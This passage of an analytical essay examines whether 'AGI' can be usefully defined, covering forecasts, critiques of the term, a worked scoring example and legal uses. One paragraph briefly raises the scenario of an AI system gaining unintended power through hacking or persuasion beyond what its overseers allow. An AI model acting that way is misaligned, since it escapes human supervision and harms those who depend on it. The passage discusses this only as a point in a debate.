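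The two-decade gap between the experts' forecast and the Metaculus forecast may partly reflect their different standards. A system could meet the weaker Metaculus standard and still do accounting poorly, which would be enough to fail the institute's. Some of the experts may also be more pessimistic than Metaculus users, since these are different groups. Legg's even odds on minimal AGI by 2028 are compatible with both forecasts.

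### Words and facts

One way to tell a dispute about words from a dispute about facts is to describe what a system does without calling it an AGI, and see who still disagrees. Agüera y Arcas and Bach could agree on how much text a model reads and what it can do afterwards. They would still disagree about whether needing so much text disqualifies it as an AGI, and no experiment would settle that. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the Nature article, takes this view of the whole question, arguing that human-level intelligence is a tangle of abilities, so machines have it in one sense and lack it in another.

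Quattrociocchi and colleagues also disagree with Chen and colleagues about the facts, predicting that current models will do much worse when a task is unfamiliar or the goal changes partway through. Testers could check this with unpublished tasks, and the result would matter even if the term AGI didn't exist.

No such result would answer Vannacci and Maudlin's objection, because they doubt that good performance alone is evidence of intelligence. Their philosophical dispute with Chen and colleagues is about what intelligence is. It does not affect whether a system meets a definition like Morris and colleagues', which is based only on what a system can do.

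Nobody seems to have published a test of whether Astra could learn an ordinary job over several months, though the result would probably be the most informative addition to what is known about it. A clear failure would count against Astra under the definitions of Legg, Hassabis, Hendrycks and colleagues, and ARC Prize, and a clear success would remove one of their main reasons for doubt. Chen and colleagues would call Astra generally intelligent in either case.

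## Whether the term should be dropped

The dispute over Astra was as much about the definition of AGI as about the machine, and some researchers conclude that people should stop using the term. MIRI (2013), a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, already counted "AGI is ill-defined" among the most common objections it heard.

Critics of the term make three separate claims, which often get merged:

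- It is *vague*, so people can't tell which machines it covers.
- It is *value-laden*, so anyone who defines it has to decide which abilities matter.
- It *refers to nothing*, because there is no such property as general intelligence.

A term can be vague, depend on value judgments, or refer to nothing, and none of these problems implies another. The $100 billion profit threshold that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on was precise but rested on a strong view of what matters. "Tall" is vague, but people do have heights. The sum of a person's age and shoe size is exact, but it isn't a property worth naming. The problems also have different remedies. Clearer definitions would help with vagueness, and open argument would help with value judgments, but a term that refers to nothing should be dropped.

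### Too close to be vague

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in a 2026 essay that AGI is a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas, and that this vagueness used to be harmless. In the early 2000s, every AI system was so far from meeting any of the definitions that the term only had to indicate a general direction. If progress had run smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, a machine might have met all the definitions at about the same time. But AI abilities have advanced unevenly, and today's systems meet some definitions while falling far short of others. One person may therefore use "AGI" for a 2025 chatbot with a search tool, while another uses it for a machine that could run civilisation without people.

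Scientists often work with vague concepts, which supports keeping the term "AGI", but only for speakers who say what they mean by it. Toner herself gives life as an example of a useful vague concept. Biologists have never agreed on a definition of species, either. Many of them define a species as a group whose members can breed with one another, which doesn't work for bacteria, since bacteria reproduce by dividing. But biologists can say which definition they are using, and most definitions classify lions and sparrows the same way. Definitions of AGI now classify the leading models differently, and those are the machines people are asking about.

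Togelius (2025) goes further in *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading*. He considers AGI undefinable, although he has written a book called *Artificial General Intelligence*. He asks what "everything" means if AGI is a system that can do everything. This is a good question, but Hendrycks and colleagues answered it with a list of ten abilities, so researchers do have definitions of AGI, many of them, and lack only agreement on which to use.

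Toner wants people to name the change they expect, such as fully automated AI research, AI as adaptable as a person, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. She would still use "superintelligence" for a distant goal, which is just as fuzzy but further off. By September 2026, executives at two companies had declared that AGI had arrived, and Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived that November, so "superintelligence" may also stop being useful as a name for a distant goal.

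### Whose abilities count

Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Leif Hancox-Li and Andrew Smart make the case about values in *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024). It has four steps:

1. To call behaviour intelligent is partly to describe it and partly to approve of it. Philosophers call such concepts "thick", and health is another.
2. Nobody can define or measure a thick concept without deciding which behaviour is good.
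3. Whoever defines AGI therefore makes ethical and political choices.
4. Many of those who define it present these choices as technical ones.

One of their examples is Morris and colleagues' decision to leave out physical tasks, which are no harder to test than mental ones. Another is the assumption, which Legg and Hutter share with much of the field, that intelligence is skill at reaching whatever goals an agent has. On that view, working out whether a goal is worth pursuing doesn't count as intelligence. A definition that did count it would favour machines able to object to their orders. Most tests also examine one system alone, though people solve many problems in groups.

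The first three steps are convincing. Legg's choice of a human reference point and Chollet's choice of tasks both depended on what people care about. But these steps are not an argument against defining AGI. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart say they do not regard value-laden assumptions as a flaw, and doctors use the word "health" even though its meaning also depends on values. The fourth step is a criticism of particular researchers, who could answer it by stating their choices openly.

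A shared standard has a drawback even when its designers are open about it. *Unsocial Intelligence* cites research on university rankings and grades of grain to warn that institutions come to organise themselves around whatever they measure. If one AGI score became official, developers would optimise for it and neglect abilities it left out.

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that a field should pursue goals whose merits people can examine. They say "AGI" gets in the way because it makes researchers with different goals sound as if they agree. It also lets researchers put off deciding what a system is for, since a general tool is supposedly good for anything. The paper calls this "generality debt", after "technical debt", the programmers' term for postponed work that gets harder the longer it waits. It proposes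 many specific goals instead, with computing power spread more evenly among them and a say for the people AI affects.

They admit that they can't rule out that a better definition would solve these problems. But they argue mainly that "intelligence" and "generality" raise such high expectations that the words will feed hype however carefully researchers define them. This is a prediction about audiences, and Huang's statements fit it well. In March 2026 he used a modest definition, an AI that briefly builds a billion-dollar company, but in his September post he declared AGI without mentioning that definition. It is less clear that a new vocabulary would change what companies build. OpenAI could delete "AGI" from its charter and still aim for machines that outperform people at most paid work.

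### Whether anything happens at the threshold

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different objection in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), published in AI as Normal Technology. They compare AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a real milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could doubt that it had gone off and it changed the world at once. They expect neither to be true of AGI.

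They expect slow economic effects because electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to spread, as firms had to develop products, train workers and reorganise. They doubt sudden danger because they distinguish a system's *capability*, the tasks it can solve, from its *power*, what its surroundings allow it to do. A machine might design excellent medical experiments, but it could not replace a medical researcher unless people let it experiment on patients. They conclude that no level of capability brings sudden effects by itself, so a company's announcement that it has built AGI gives businesses and governments nothing to act on.

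Later events have been consistent with this. Interest rates hardly moved when OpenAI released Astra, though one would also expect that if Astra is not an AGI.

The distinction between capability and power is less secure. A system that is good at breaking into computers or persuading people can acquire power that nobody meant to give it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that businesses have strong reasons to supervise their systems and that regulators can add to those reasons. They may be right, but their answer is a prediction about how people will behave and does not follow from the distinction.

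In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra challenged the other part of the argument by asking Narayanan what would happen if AI became much better at applying what it learned in one kind of work to another. He thinks much of the learning has to happen inside real organisations doing real tasks, which limits its speed. A machine that learned a job as quickly as a new employee would still face that limit, but it would need far less special preparation than current products do. If any threshold matters to the economy, then, it probably involves learning, which Legg's definition requires and a simple count of present skills leaves out.

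Narayanan and Kapoor concede that AI capable of improving itself without limit could cause abrupt changes, and they want early warning of it. But they point out that definitions of AGI do not measure this capability. They accept that some thresholds may matter, but deny that AGI is one of them.

### Whether there is anything to define

The philosopher Shannon Vallor thinks richer scientific ideas can replace the concept of general intelligence. In an October 2025 post quoted in 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025), she compares the concept to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. Chemists dropped phlogiston when oxygen explained burning better.

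Like LeCun, the psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists. She told Scientific American that different problems need different abilities, which can conflict. Young children learn fast and flexibly, but their rapidly changing minds make them poor long-term planners.

Melanie Mitchell (2024), writing in Science, is more cautious. She reports that most cognitive scientists would reject the idea that intelligence is a quantity that can be increased along a single scale. They see intelligence as a mixture of general and specialised abilities suited to a way of life, and many of them doubt that it can be separated from the body or from other people. She leaves open whether AGI is a coherent idea and thinks only long-term research will settle it. Intuition has been a poor guide, as when scholars wrongly thought that chess and translation would require general intelligence.

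These objections are strong against views that treat general intelligence as a single quantity, as universal intelligence does, or as a hidden cause of good test scores. They are much weaker against a definition that lists what a machine must do. Judges can award a decathlon medal for results in ten events even if sports scientists have not found a single underlying "athleticism". Similarly, a description of a machine with all of Gopnik's conflicting abilities would still be meaningful, although the conflicts would make the machine harder to build.

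Anyone who thinks the term refers to nothing also has to give up some popular criticisms. If there is no such property, the claim that AGI is decades away is as confused as the claim that it has arrived. Goldfeder and colleagues at least avoid this inconsistency, since they call AGI a flawed concept and propose another target.

### Who benefits from the vagueness

Gopnik also called AGI "a very good marketing slogan". Barfield (2025) reported in *Startups and academics clash* that many researchers regard companies' claims to be close to AGI as marketing spin. Narayanan and Kapoor note that companies have enormous incentives to call an upcoming system an AGI, since part of their market value may depend on the promise of AGI.

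Some company leaders have played down the term. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time, and that people would probably not agree even on the year it arrived. Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce called the obsession with AGI "hypnosis" in a 2025 podcast interview that Gizmodo reported. Brockman called AGI "blurry" in September 2026, the same month he said he thought OpenAI had reached it, but no result could refute such a claim if the term is blurry.

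That is a stronger reason to demand definitions than to abandon the word. Legg could say that Astra fell short of OpenAI's definition because OpenAI had published one. Sceptics benefit from vagueness too. A critic who says only that a machine lacks "real" general intelligence can keep saying so whatever the machine does, whereas Marcus and Brundage could be proved wrong because they named ten tasks. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) calls AGI a term of hype but still proposes a new test for it.

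### One score or ten

Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to call patients for several weeks after surgery and notice if they are getting worse. The hospital can choose between GPT-5, with the scores Hendrycks and colleagues gave it, and an invented rival.

| | GPT-5 | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and writing | 10 | 8 |
| Mathematics | 10 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 6 | 6 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 7 |
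| Other six abilities together | 31 | 27 |
| **Total** | **57** | **52** |

A manager who saw only the totals would choose GPT-5, even though most of its lead comes from mathematics, which the job hardly needs, and it can't remember what a patient said the week before. If she saw the separate scores, she would notice its zero for long-term memory and either choose the rival or ask whether notes from earlier calls could make up for it.

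The single score also has advantages. She could compare fifty products in a minute, and a seller could not advertise only its product's best ability. To use the list, she has to know which abilities the job requires, and she may guess wrong because researchers haven't yet shown how a weakness in each one affects real work. The list still depends on value judgements, because somebody chose the ten abilities. She would learn more from a trial with a few dozen patients and a nurse listening in than from either the score or the list.

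A health minister planning for the next decade, by contrast, can't run a trial for every job in the country. She can quickly see that the technology is improving from the rise in the overall score, from 27 for GPT-4 to 57 for GPT-5. To decide whether to retrain receptionists or radiologists, she would also need the separate scores, and probably tests of the work itself.

### Contracts, laws and forecasts

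Some courts and governments can't leave the meaning of AGI open. Mitchell reports that a lawsuit Elon Musk filed against OpenAI depended on whether GPT-4 was an "AGI algorithm", which a court can't decide without settling what the phrase means. Governments also mention AGI in official strategies, and Wang told Scientific American that nobody could write a regulation to fit every definition of it.

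But a law needs only one definition, which it can state in its opening clauses, and lawyers are used to words that have a special meaning within a single document. Forecasts can define their terms too, and both Metaculus questions are usable because each specifies what would count. OpenAI and Microsoft's latest agreement avoids the problem because any accountant can check its terms.

These uses require a stated criterion, but it need not be the same one everywhere. Nobody can impose a single meaning anyway. Astronomers could vote in 2006 on what counts as a planet because they had a body with the standing to hold the vote. But Interconnects' *AGI is what you want it to be* points out that no regulator or academic community controls the term "AGI". A legislator worried about machines taking over AI research would do better to name that ability in the law, since a system might acquire it long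 before or long after it met any definition of AGI.
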